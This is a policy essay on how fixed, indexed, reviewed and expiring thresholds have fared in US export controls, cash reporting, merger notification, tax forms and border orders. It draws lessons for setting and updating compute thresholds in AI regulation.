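The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. In one of the guide's examples, an AMD Opteron processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and performs two operations per cycle:

0.3 × 2.6 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.00156 WT

The 2006 limit was 0.75 WT, so a supercomputer needed 481 of these processors to exceed it, or only 47 of the vector processors in the guide's Cray X1E example.

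Processors count together only if a specialised network connects them. If a buyer links servers with ordinary Ethernet, the whole cluster has the rating of its fastest server. A cluster of 10,000 four-Opteron servers linked this way rates 0.00624 WT, the same as one of those servers. Officials had built the idea of a lowest controllable level into the formula by leaving out the clusters they could not control.

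The limit still needed raising, and in December 2009 the Wassenaar countries agreed to double it to 1.5 WT. The United States held back the change until the president had reported to Congress (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2010). The president sent the report in February 2011, and the new limit took effect that June, 18 months after the agreement (Federal Register, 2011). The statutory waiting period accounts for only two of those 18 months.

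Manufacturers had meanwhile begun selling eight-core processors. The Wassenaar countries agreed to double the limit again in December 2011, and the United States adopted the new limit of 3.0 WT in July 2012, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). Congress did not contest the change. From 2006 to 2012 the limit rose about 25% a year, much more slowly than in the 1990s, probably in part because ordinary clusters no longer counted. The United States raised the limit again in 2014 and 2016.

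### What discretion achieved

Discretion to change the threshold worked better for computer exports than for cash reports, where the Treasury has never changed the $10,000 figure. One likely reason is that computer makers lost sales when the limit was too low, and they had an organisation to complain through. Bank customers lose very little by having to show identification and have no such organisation.

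Every change to the main US export limit on computers between 1992 and 2012 was an increase. In 1999, a House committee proposed lowering the limits for China if China refused inspections, but the limits kept rising. AI developers are much like computer makers, so they will probably press regulators to raise compute thresholds. It is less clear who would press for lower ones if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

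Industry pressure did not make the revisions timely either. In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. The Commerce Department set its limit of 195 MTOPS a year later.

Officials had to justify each increase, but a poor justification had few consequences. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2006, and the increases went ahead anyway. The administration often said that computers had become "widely available" or "uncontrollable", terms that GAO could not find defined in any law or regulation.

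Each increase also raised the question of what the limit was for. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on these computers and was keeping them only because the 1998 Act required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. The controls therefore continued, although two administrations had doubted they could work.

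### How exporting a computer differs from training a model

Export limits apply to a computer's speed, while training-compute thresholds apply to the total amount of computation used to train a model. A slow computer can reach any total if it runs for long enough, so a limit on speed cannot substitute for a compute threshold.

Exported computers are also hard to track. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which later returned it. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections. A large training run, by contrast, takes place in a data centre the developer controls, so a regulator knows whom to ask about it, though asking only helps if the developer is willing to answer.

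The industry's main argument against export limits was that a foreign company would make the sale instead. That argument is much weaker against a reporting threshold. Refusing a licence achieves nothing if the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere, but a report on a model's risks can be useful even if ten other companies have trained similar models.

The idea of a lowest controllable level also applies to AI. A training run of 10^25 operations is still fairly hard to hide, but if regulators kept lowering the threshold to match better algorithms, they would eventually have to find runs that a small company could carry out on rented computers without anyone noticing.

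## What could thresholds be indexed to, and what has indexing done elsewhere?

Indexing adjusts a threshold automatically by a published formula, so no amendment is needed each time prices rise or training runs grow. Two bills in Congress would index the $10,000 cash threshold to consumer prices. American merger and tax law already have indexed thresholds, and the merger threshold provides good evidence of how companies behave once a rule stops covering them. Compute has no obvious equivalent of a consumer price index, and the possible indexes respond differently to cheaper chips and better algorithms.

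### From $10,000 to $30,000

Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced the House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), in March 2025. The Senate bill, *S. 3017* (2025), is better known as the STREAMLINE Act. Both would require the Treasury to raise the threshold to $30,000 within 180 days and adjust it every five years for the change in consumer prices. They would do the same for the $10,000 threshold at which car dealers and other non-financial businesses report cash.

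Banks generally have to file suspicious activity reports only above $5,000. Both bills would double that threshold, but only the House bill would then index it. The Senate bill would leave it fixed at $10,000. It would also preserve the Treasury's power to lower thresholds and to issue local orders like the one near the Mexican border.

In *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a statement from his office, Loudermilk argues that Congress meant to monitor significant and unusual transactions, but that inflation has made common ones reportable too.

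In GAO's data, only 21% of the reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023 were for more than $30,000, so the new threshold would have removed roughly 79% of them. Two Republican committee chairmen wrote that about 21.5 million reports were filed in 2025, in a letter that the law firm Orrick summarises in *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). If the same share exceeded $30,000, about 4.5 million of those would remain.

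The savings would be smaller than the number of reports suggests. The chairmen's letter puts the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year. Removing 17 million reports would save about $58 million, or 0.1% of that cost, at FinCEN's average of $3.40 each. At $81 each, the highest estimate GAO heard, it would save $1.4 billion, a little over 2%. Banks might save more if they also stopped questioning customers about small deposits, but most of their compliance costs evidently come from other duties.

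After inflation, a $30,000 threshold would have been worth 41% of the 1972 threshold in 2023, and it is worth slightly less now. Congress would in effect return the threshold to its mid-1980s value and hold it there.

Adjusting the threshold every five years would not keep the number of reports perfectly steady. At 3% inflation, $30,000 loses about 14% of its value in five years. Given the spread of transaction sizes in GAO's data, the number of reports would rise by about 20% before an adjustment to $35,000 brought it back down. Yearly adjustments would avoid this, but banks would have to update their software and retrain their tellers more often.

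### Has the Treasury proposed an increase?

The House Financial Services Committee approved Loudermilk's bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. The bill reached the House calendar in March. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee in October 2025. Neither chamber appears to have voted on its bill.

The Treasury could act without them. In December 2025, ICBA and its state affiliates asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise the threshold to $30,000 by regulation. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it. She replied that the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

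In September, Bessent said the Treasury was working on threshold increases that would take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A restaurant that had banked at the same branch for 20 years might get a higher threshold than one that opened its account last month. Unlike indexing, this change would not by itself stop inflation from eroding the thresholds.

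These are only statements, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign of a proposed rule to raise the $10,000 threshold. FinCEN took comments until 9 June 2026 on a broad reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, but Roland notes that the proposal did not include higher thresholds. A further proposal in November would relieve banks of repeated checks on the owners of companies that open accounts, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*.

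Law enforcement is probably one obstacle. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association that supports a higher threshold, acknowledged in a letter to the Treasury that government partners at a roundtable had raised concerns about an increase.

### Merger notifications: what companies did when the threshold rose

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. Congress raised the main threshold from a deal size of $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. Prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so $15 million in 1976 was equivalent to about $45 million by then. The increase did little more than restore the threshold's original value.

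Notifications fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal year 2002. The end of the 1990s merger boom accounts for some of this drop, so the totals alone can't show how much of it came from the higher threshold.

The economist Thomas Wollmann separated the two causes in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) by comparing newly exempt mergers, which would have needed notification before the rule change but not after it, with larger mergers that needed it throughout. He split each group into mergers between competitors in the same industry and other mergers. A weaker economy should have affected both groups. Any effect of the exemption should have appeared among the newly exempt mergers, and mainly among those between competitors, since most mergers the authorities challenge are of that kind.

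Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The exemption did not change which mergers were legal. The authorities can challenge an anticompetitive merger of any size, but they rarely did so when companies did not have to report it.

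An increase in mergers between competitors does not prove that customers were worse off, but Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics suggests that they were. He found that when companies had to notify the FTC of acquisitions that would have reduced local competition, the agency often blocked them. It almost never blocked such acquisitions when they were exempt, and he linked the resulting concentration to worse care.

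Raising a threshold to correct for inflation can also change behaviour. The 2001 increase in the merger-notification threshold was easy to justify on those grounds, but companies used the exemption to do deals that they had previously avoided. GAO's estimates for cash reports assume that customers would not change their behaviour. Under a $30,000 threshold, however, a drug dealer with $25,000 could deposit it all at once without triggering a CTR. The bank might still file a suspicious activity report, so the change would be less drastic than an exemption from merger notification.

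### An index that follows the economy

Since 2005 the FTC has adjusted the merger threshold every year for the change in gross national product, the total income of a country's residents. This keeps the threshold roughly constant relative to the size of the economy. The threshold was $133.9 million in 2026. Indexing it to consumer prices would have raised it only to about $88 million, because the economy also grew in real terms.

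The index can also lower the threshold. The threshold fell from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010, after the financial crisis, and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, after the first year of the pandemic. Neither cut needed a vote, and it is hard to imagine Congress passing a law to lower the threshold by 2%.

An index corrects for the size of a typical case, but the number of cases can still rise and fall. Even with an indexed threshold, there were 716 merger notifications in fiscal 2009 and 3,520 in fiscal 2021, mostly because companies merge much more in good years than in bad ones.

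### The $600 tax form

American businesses report to the Internal Revenue Service many of the payments they make for services, such as a shop's payment to a freelance designer. The 1954 tax code already set the threshold for these reports at $600 a year, or about $7,200 in 2025 dollars. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised it to $2,000 for payments made from 2026 on and indexed it from 2027.

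As with the cash bills, Congress chose a round number, $2,000, that is far below the original threshold's inflation-adjusted value. It is worth about 28% of what $600 was worth in 1954, and indexing will keep it at that level. We don't yet know how this works in practice, because businesses will send the first forms under the new threshold in early 2027.

The formula calculates each year's threshold from the original $2,000 and total inflation since the base year, then rounds to the nearest $100, so small annual increases add up. At 2% inflation, $2,040 rounds down to $2,000 in the first year, but $2,081 rounds up to $2,100 in the second. If officials instead applied each year's inflation to the previous rounded figure, they would get $2,040 every year and round it back down to $2,000.

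In 2021 Congress lowered the threshold at which payment apps and online marketplaces report a seller's income from $20,000 and 200 transactions to $600. The IRS repeatedly postponed the change after complaints, and the same 2025 law restored the old threshold without indexing it. People noticed this cut at once, but they protested much less as inflation reduced the real value of the older $600 threshold twelvefold over seven decades.

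### What could a compute threshold follow?

No compute threshold now in force is indexed. A consumer price index would be almost useless, because it would raise a threshold of 10^25 operations by only a few percent a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. The table shows how five other possible indexes respond to technical progress.

| Index or trigger | Data it needs | When chips get cheaper | When algorithms improve |
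|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly multiplier | None after adoption | No response | No response |
| Fraction of the largest run | Compute of the largest run | Rises if leaders train larger models | No direct response |
| Dollar cost of training | Chip use and prices | Rises in operations | No response |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Company accounts | No direct response | No direct response |
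| Measured capability | Test results | No direct response | Falls in operations |

### A fixed yearly multiplier

The simplest index multiplies the threshold by the same number every year:

T(t) = T₀ × m^t

The threshold after t years is T₀ × mᵗ, where T₀ is the starting threshold and m is the yearly multiplier. Developers can calculate the threshold years ahead, and regulators don't need to collect any data. The formula is also hard to manipulate, although a developer might delay a training run until the threshold rises. Raising the threshold in small monthly steps, about 14% each for a fivefold yearly increase, would leave little to gain from waiting.

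If a threshold rises at a preset rate, legislators have to guess how fast training compute will grow, and any error compounds. Suppose the EU had multiplied its threshold by five each year from December 2023, matching Epoch AI's central estimate of growth in the largest runs. By July 2026 the threshold would have reached about 6.4 × 10^26 operations. The largest known training run at that point, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, so the rule would have covered no publicly known model. With a multiplier of four, the threshold would have been about 3.6 × 10^26, and the rule would have covered both Grok 4 and Grok 3.

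Some developers have probably done larger runs in secret, so the fivefold version might still have covered somebody. But using a multiplier of five instead of four, a difference within the uncertainty of Epoch's estimate, determines whether the law covers any known model after less than three years. A multiplier would be safer with a review date or a cap tied to actual training runs.

Legislators worried about an absolute level of danger would choose a multiplier below one, so that the threshold fell as algorithms improved. That multiplier would be even harder to set, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more than estimates of growth in training runs.

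### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold follows the largest training run so far, so regulators don't have to guess the growth rate. In one version, described by Kumar and Manning, a regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute.

They forecast that this threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest training run, would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed 10^25 FLOP would rise from 22 to 48 a year. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would capture 6 to 8 models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would capture 20 to 24.

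The medians are stable partly because of how the forecast works. Kumar and Manning give about 90% of training compute to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 0.39 times the largest. When the largest run uses a share s of all training compute, the number of models in the band is roughly:

0.9 / (0.39 × s)

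The total amount of compute cancels out, so the count doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. If the largest run uses about 16% of the total, their median share, the formula gives about 14 models. It gives 46 if the largest run uses only 5%, and about five if it uses half. A frontier-relative threshold therefore corrects for growth in compute, but it will still cover more models if more companies train models close to the largest.

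Because of this uncertainty, the 90% ranges run from 7 to 25 models in 2025 and from 7 to 35 in 2028. There is some independent support for the stable trend in earlier counts. The band contained 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, while the total above 10^23 operations rose from 2 to 54. A relative threshold covers more models when the largest models' lead over the rest stops growing. In 2024, the year's largest known model was slightly smaller than the previous year's, and Kumar and Manning estimate that the band contained about 31 models.

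To set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, the regulator has to know that figure, which developers increasingly keep secret. It could collect the figure in confidence, but anyone could then multiply the published threshold by ten to recover it. Publishing a rounded threshold, or one based on several large runs, would reveal less. A developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction may also refuse to disclose its figure.

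One company could also move the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which used 10^26 operations. If a developer then trained a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, and models between those two figures would no longer be covered. A developer has little reason to spend that much money to help its competitors, but it could exaggerate a reported figure without spending anything. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run, or on the median of the top five developers' largest runs, would make it less sensitive to one company.

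Cheaper chips raise this threshold only if the leading developers use them to train larger models, and better algorithms change it only if they change how much compute those developers use. A developer who matches last year's best model with a hundredth of the compute would stay below the threshold.

### The dollar cost of training

A cost test covers a model if its training cost more than a set amount, such as the $100 million in California's vetoed SB 1047. As chips improve, the same money buys more operations, so a model can use more compute before the test covers it.

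In 2023, $100 million bought about 5 × 10^25 operations, based on the estimated cost of GPT-4's training run. If the compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, it doubles about every 21 months.

| Doublings | Years since 2023 | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 × 10^25 | $200 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million |
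| 3 | 5.2 | 4 × 10^26 | $25 million |

After two doublings, a start-up with $50 million to spend could reach California's current compute threshold but would still fall below the $100 million test.

However, even a cost test falls quickly relative to the largest training runs. If those runs grew fivefold a year for 3.5 years, they would be about 270 times as large, while $100 million would buy only four times as many operations. The threshold would have fallen nearly 70-fold relative to the largest runs because leading developers' budgets had grown. A cost test protects small developers well, but it does not cover a constant number of leading ones.

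Cost is also harder to measure than a count of operations. In 2024, $100 million bought about 7.5 × 10^25 operations based on GPT-4's costs, adjusted for better chips, but about 1.4 × 10^26 at the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used. A company that owns its chips can choose how quickly to write off their cost, and one that rents them from an investor might get a discount. SB 1047 addressed this by valuing the computing at average cloud prices when training began. That makes the test harder to manipulate, but a regulator then has to determine an average price for chips that few companies can rent.

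Better algorithms have no effect on a cost test, except that the models below it become more capable each year.

### The developer's revenue or research spending

Another approach is to base the threshold on the size of the developer rather than the model. California and New York already do this for their heavier duties, using $500 million revenue tests. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for making the developer the main trigger. They suggest research and development spending as a possible measure, for example $1 billion a year. They reason that many risks come from how a company works, including how it secures its systems and uses models internally, and don't depend on the size of any single training run.

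Auditors already check revenue, and a company rarely wants to understate it to investors. But a corporate group could put its AI work into a separate firm with little revenue, so the law has to count affiliates' revenue together. Research spending is easier to manipulate because companies have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as research.

A revenue threshold can miss important developers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A threshold based on research spending could cover it. A revenue threshold alone would also cover supermarkets and oil companies with no advanced models, which is why California and New York combine it with a compute threshold.

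Neither measure responds directly to cheaper chips or better algorithms, and neither would cover a company with ten employees and a dangerous model. That exclusion suits a rule meant to spare small companies but is a serious gap in one meant to catch every dangerous model. A fixed revenue test also needs to be indexed, and gross national product would be a reasonable choice.

### Measured capability

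A capability trigger covers models that score above a set level on tests, however much compute they used. It is the only one of the five that automatically follows algorithmic progress.

For example, a threshold could be set at the capability GPT-4 had in early 2023, which OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to reach. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, a developer could reach the same level with about 10^23 operations in early 2026. The capability threshold would therefore come to cover far more models than a threshold fixed at 10^25 operations. That wider coverage would be justified only if GPT-4's abilities were dangerous in themselves.

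Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the best model's score. On the scale Ho and colleagues built, the best scores rise by about 0.55 a year, so a threshold 0.55 below the top score would cover models up to about a year behind. It would cover an efficient model trained with little compute and stop covering an old one trained with a lot. However, a model that was dangerous in absolute terms could also drop below the threshold only because its competitors had improved.

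The main difficulty is the data. Developers can still game the tests, and the results still come too late for duties that apply during training. Somebody also has to write new tests as models master the old ones. If every developer had to run the tests to find out whether the law applied, even hobbyists would have to pay for testing, though a low compute threshold could limit this to larger models.

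### What happens to the models an index releases?

The main objection to an index that rises with the largest training runs is that it can exempt dangerous models. A threshold that starts at 10^25 operations and rises fivefold a year reaches 1.25 × 10^27 after three years, and the developer of a new model just below it has no duties under the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that model is as capable as one trained with about 3.4 × 10^28 operations would have been at the start, more than 3,000 times the original threshold. Progress in larger models doesn't make this model safer, except where those larger models help people build defences.

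Wollmann's study strengthens this objection. A regulator may keep the legal power to act below a threshold, as the European Commission does, and still hardly ever use it because nobody tells it what happens there. Developers could also plan around the exemption. A company whose model would slightly exceed the threshold might train it with slightly less compute, or wait for the threshold's next increase, to avoid the cost of the safety work.

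Supporters of an index can respond by proposing two tiers of duties. The 10^25 threshold could stay fixed for a short notification, while duties on testing, security and risk assessment would apply only to models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. On Kumar and Manning's medians, about 15 new models would face the full duties in 2026, and roughly 17 others above 10^25 would need only the notification. The number needing only the notification would grow to about 33 a year by 2028, but each notification would take little work. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest making duties more proportionate for less risky models instead of excluding models altogether.

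The notification would also give regulators a list of the cases below the main threshold, which the antitrust authorities lacked after 2001. A list doesn't show which models are dangerous, so the lower tier would need at least a basic capability test. Full duties could then still apply to a model that did well on tests related to biological weapons or cyberattacks, however far the threshold rose.

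The law could also treat new models differently from existing ones. If a rising index automatically ended the duties for an existing model, its developer could stop monitoring it while millions of people still used it. Under a stricter rule, the developer would keep its duties until tests showed the model no longer needed them, and the higher threshold would apply only to models trained later. This costs more, and the tests have to be good enough to justify ending the duties.

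Cash reporting could have tiers too. America's Credit Unions proposed a simplified "CTR-Lite" for long-standing, low-risk members, which would take less work to file but still record the transaction. It would protect privacy less than a higher threshold would, because the government would still receive a report on the customer.

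## Do expiry dates and compulsory reviews keep thresholds up to date?

Lawmakers who don't trust an index can try to make officials revisit a threshold. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A duty to review requires an official to report on the threshold by a deadline, but the threshold stays in force whatever the report recommends, and even if no report appears. The weakest device is a power to revise the threshold with no deadline, since an official may never use it.

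The three devices differ mainly in who has to act for the number to stay the same. Under a sunset clause, the rule's supporters have to win a renewal. Under the other two, the number stays by default, and anyone who wants a new one has to persuade the officials in charge.

American cash reporting uses expiry dates, compulsory reviews and a power to revise the threshold. The Treasury has had the power to revise the $10,000 threshold since 1972 and has never used it. Expiry dates and compulsory reviews have had more varied results.

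### The form that expires every three years

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it collects information from the public. Each approval lasts at most three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA)* explains that if an approval lapses, the public does not have to provide the information. The $10,000 figure has no expiry date, but FinCEN has to keep renewing its approval to collect CTRs.

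Renewal is fairly easy. The agency publishes a notice, takes comments and applies to OMB, which has 60 days to decide. If OMB doesn't answer, the agency can treat its request as approved for up to a year.

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (February 2024) proposed to renew the currency transaction report (CTR) "without change", as the agency had in 2020. The notice counted 20.6 million reports from 15,468 institutions in 2022. It estimated that they took 2.7 million hours, at eight minutes each, and cost $76 million, assuming that tellers do 90% of the work. FinCEN kept its eight-minute estimate from 2020 because none of the 18 people and organisations that commented that year had sent data contradicting it.

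Other official estimates are much higher. The Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) points out that FinCEN's own 2020 analysis allowed 22 to 24 minutes for non-bank filers without automated systems, and that the CTR form gives an average of 40 minutes. At 40 minutes per report and the same hourly wage, the reports would cost $380 million a year.

The American Bankers Association objected to the renewal in April 2024. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2024) argued that $10,000 was no longer an unusually large sum, that FinCEN had badly underestimated the work, and that banks often had to file both a CTR and a suspicious activity report on the same transaction. The association's four-day survey of its members that March drew replies from 145 banks, and more than a quarter of them said that CTRs took between 25%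 and 50% of their spending on Bank Secrecy Act compliance.

Those shares can't be typical. If the reports accounted for a quarter of the $59 billion a year that two committee chairmen gave as the Act's total cost, each of the roughly 21.5 million reports would cost nearly $700, but the highest estimate GAO heard was $81. Still, 87% of the banks in the survey disagreed with FinCEN's time estimate, and the association was right that FinCEN needed a proper survey to settle the matter.

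In July the association asked OMB to renew the approval only if FinCEN accepted a deadline for starting such a survey and a formal review of the CTR rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA submits comment letter on collection requirements for CTRs, SARs* (2024). The threshold stayed at $10,000. *OMB control number*, a third-party copy of OMB's records, gives 30 September 2027 as the expiry date of the approval for the casino rules. FinCEN applied for those rules and the main form together, so the form probably comes up for renewal then too.

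The expiry date made FinCEN publish its cost estimate and take comments, which no other part of the law had made it do that year. But the process is mostly about paperwork. In its notice, FinCEN asked whether the reports were necessary and how long they took. It did not ask whether $10,000 was still the right figure. OMB can also refuse approval, which is its strongest sanction, but the threat is not believable because refusal would put 20 million reports a year at risk.

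Agencies across the government have become good at renewing on time. The Congressional Research Service found that reported violations of the Act, which include lapsed approvals, fell from more than 800 in fiscal 1998 to 15 in fiscal 2007. This is good evidence that an expiry date gets agencies to file for renewal, but the figures don't show how often they change the form when they renew.

### The review that Congress ordered

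Reviews in 2004 and 2019 did not change the cash threshold. Congress then passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. According to GAO, the Act required the Treasury to review all its Bank Secrecy Act regulations, to review the CTR requirements and propose rules to cut unnecessary work, and to report on whether the dollar thresholds should change. All three reports were due by January 2022.

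The Treasury had not finished the threshold review by July 2024, two and a half years after the deadline. It still does not appear to have published the review, and institutions have filed roughly 100 million CTRs since the deadline.

FinCEN renewed its paperwork approval in 2024, while the Treasury was years late with the review. The reviews were more work, and the same Act gave FinCEN many other new tasks. But missing the two deadlines also had very different consequences. FinCEN might have lost the reports if it had let its approval lapse, whereas the Treasury's late review left the existing threshold in place, which suited the law enforcement agencies that wanted no change.

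A deadline therefore seems to work best when the agency responsible would dislike what happens if it does nothing. Congress could have set such a deadline in 2020 by having the threshold rise to $20,000 in January 2022 unless the Treasury had reported by then.

### Four border orders in a row

FinCEN's orders for money services businesses near the Mexican border are a better test of short expiry periods, because their reporting threshold itself expires. In 1988 Congress let the Treasury issue local reporting orders, which now last at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews them. Under the Treasury's 1989 rules, officials were to send confidential orders to particular businesses by certified mail. FinCEN instead publishes the border orders, which apply to every money services business in the areas they list.

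| In force | Reports required from | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April to 9 September 2025 | Above $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | $1,000 | The same ZIP codes, more of Texas and two Arizona counties |
| 7 March to 2 September 2026 | $1,000 | Five Texas, four Arizona and three New Mexico counties, and the California ZIP codes |
| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | $1,000 | ZIP codes in five Texas and three New Mexico counties |

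The orders have run without a gap. FinCEN announced the first renewal on 8 September 2025, the day before the original order expired, according to Valuta Corporation's *Notice of Reissued Geographic Targeting Order*, a court filing by one of the businesses that sued. Each order can last no more than 180 days, but by 1 March 2027 successive orders will have been in force for almost two years.

FinCEN's stated reasons for the orders have hardly changed. *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), the March order, cites the Treasury's efforts against drug cartels "along the southwest border of United States". The original 2025 order and the September 2026 order use the same words. Neither 2026 order gives the number of reports that earlier orders produced or mentions a case that they helped to solve. FinCEN's September announcement, nearly 17 months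 after the first order took effect, still referred to leads that investigators would be able to develop in the future.

The area has also spread well beyond the border. The current order includes San Juan County, in the far north-west of New Mexico next to Colorado.

The threshold did change at the first renewal. FinCEN raised it from $200 to $1,000 to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*, but also extended the order to more places. The expiry date made this a convenient time to raise the threshold, but businesses in California and Texas had already won court orders against the $200 version.

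### What the courts added

Novedades y Servicios, the San Diego business in the California case, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000 and so had never filed a CTR. Its owner estimated that the $200 order covered at least 99% of its transactions and would add 14 or more hours of paperwork a day. The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered such burdens was a draft memo dated "March XX", with edits still marked and the approval dates blank.

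The government argued that the order was too specific and temporary to count as a rule, which FinCEN would have had to propose publicly and open to comment. The Ninth Circuit replied that a rule can be temporary, and that FinCEN could not avoid the usual procedure by calling its rule an order. The court also noted that such orders can be "renewed repeatedly".

The orders' short terms nearly helped the government avoid judicial review. The business sued in April 2025, and the appeals court did not rule until July 2026, when the third order was in force. At the hearing in February, one judge asked whether the whole appeal was moot because the $200 order had expired, according to Bloomberg Law's *Treasury Pressed on Appeal Over Bar for California Money Firms* (2026). The government also argued that only the original order was under review. If courts accepted that argument, an agency could avoid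 review by replacing each order before an appeal was finished.

Businesses in Texas have sued too. A federal court in San Antonio blocked the order for the businesses that sued there, and a court in El Paso followed that judge's reasoning and did the same in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, heard arguments in the San Antonio case in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reports that one judge there called the choice of areas "random" because the order left out ZIP codes five minutes away. The Fifth Circuit had not ruled by early September 2026.

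When FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, it dropped California and Arizona, which are both in the Ninth Circuit, and kept Texas and New Mexico, where no appeals court had ruled. The previous order had expired on the same day everywhere, so the expiry date doesn't account for the difference. The Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a statement from the businesses' lawyers, attributes the change to the Ninth Circuit ruling. FinCEN's announcement doesn't explain the change, but no other explanation fits as well. The injunction covered only southern California, so FinCEN gave up more than it had to.

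This evidence suggests that orders with short terms are mostly renewed. Each expiry gave FinCEN a chance to narrow the orders, but it did so only under outside pressure. The clearest benefit was that, after the ruling, FinCEN could end the order in Arizona by leaving the state out of the next one.

### Other laws that expired

Better-known sunset clauses have had similar results. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. As that date approached, Congress passed a short extension, and in March 2006 it made 14 of the provisions permanent and renewed the other two for a limited time. It kept renewing those two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate could not agree on a bill.

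Sometimes a law expires but the rules made under it stay in force. The statute behind the computer export controls expired in 1994 and again in 2001. Presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers, renewing the emergency every year, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often laws survive their expiry dates. They do suggest that renewal is likely when a well-organised part of the government wants the power. Most of the Patriot Act provisions survived their first expiry date with the support of investigators, who also want to keep the $10,000 threshold.

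### What happens if nobody acts

| Design | If nobody acts | Who has to act to prevent that? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold with a power to revise | It stays, and coverage usually widens | People who want less coverage |
| Fixed threshold with a duty to review | The same, and the review is late | People who want less coverage |
| Indexed threshold | It keeps its place relative to the index | People who want a different threshold |
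| Threshold with a sunset clause | The duty to report ends | People who want the reports |

If the CTR rule had a real sunset clause, police forces, prosecutors and the Treasury would lobby for renewal, and they would probably succeed. Congress might use the occasion to raise the threshold. The risk of losing the reports by accident looks small, though the Patriot Act lapse of 2020 shows it isn't zero.

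AI thresholds differ because the companies with the most money and the best information would save on compliance if the rule lapsed, and the regulators are new. As Galvin and Hacker observed of policy drift, those who like the current coverage of a fixed threshold only have to block amendments. A sunset clause would instead let developers who dislike the rule end it by blocking its renewal or delaying renewal past the expiry date. In the EU, that could end the duties to test models and report serious incidents when the models were more capable than ever.

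A legislature may still want a sunset clause for an AI rule if it isn't sure that compute is worth regulating. It could let the threshold expire but keep the duty, with a fallback threshold applying after the expiry date. If legislators then failed to agree on a new threshold, developers would still have an imperfect one to follow.

### California and the European Commission

California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, so the public doesn't yet know whether it wants to raise or lower the threshold of 10^26 operations.

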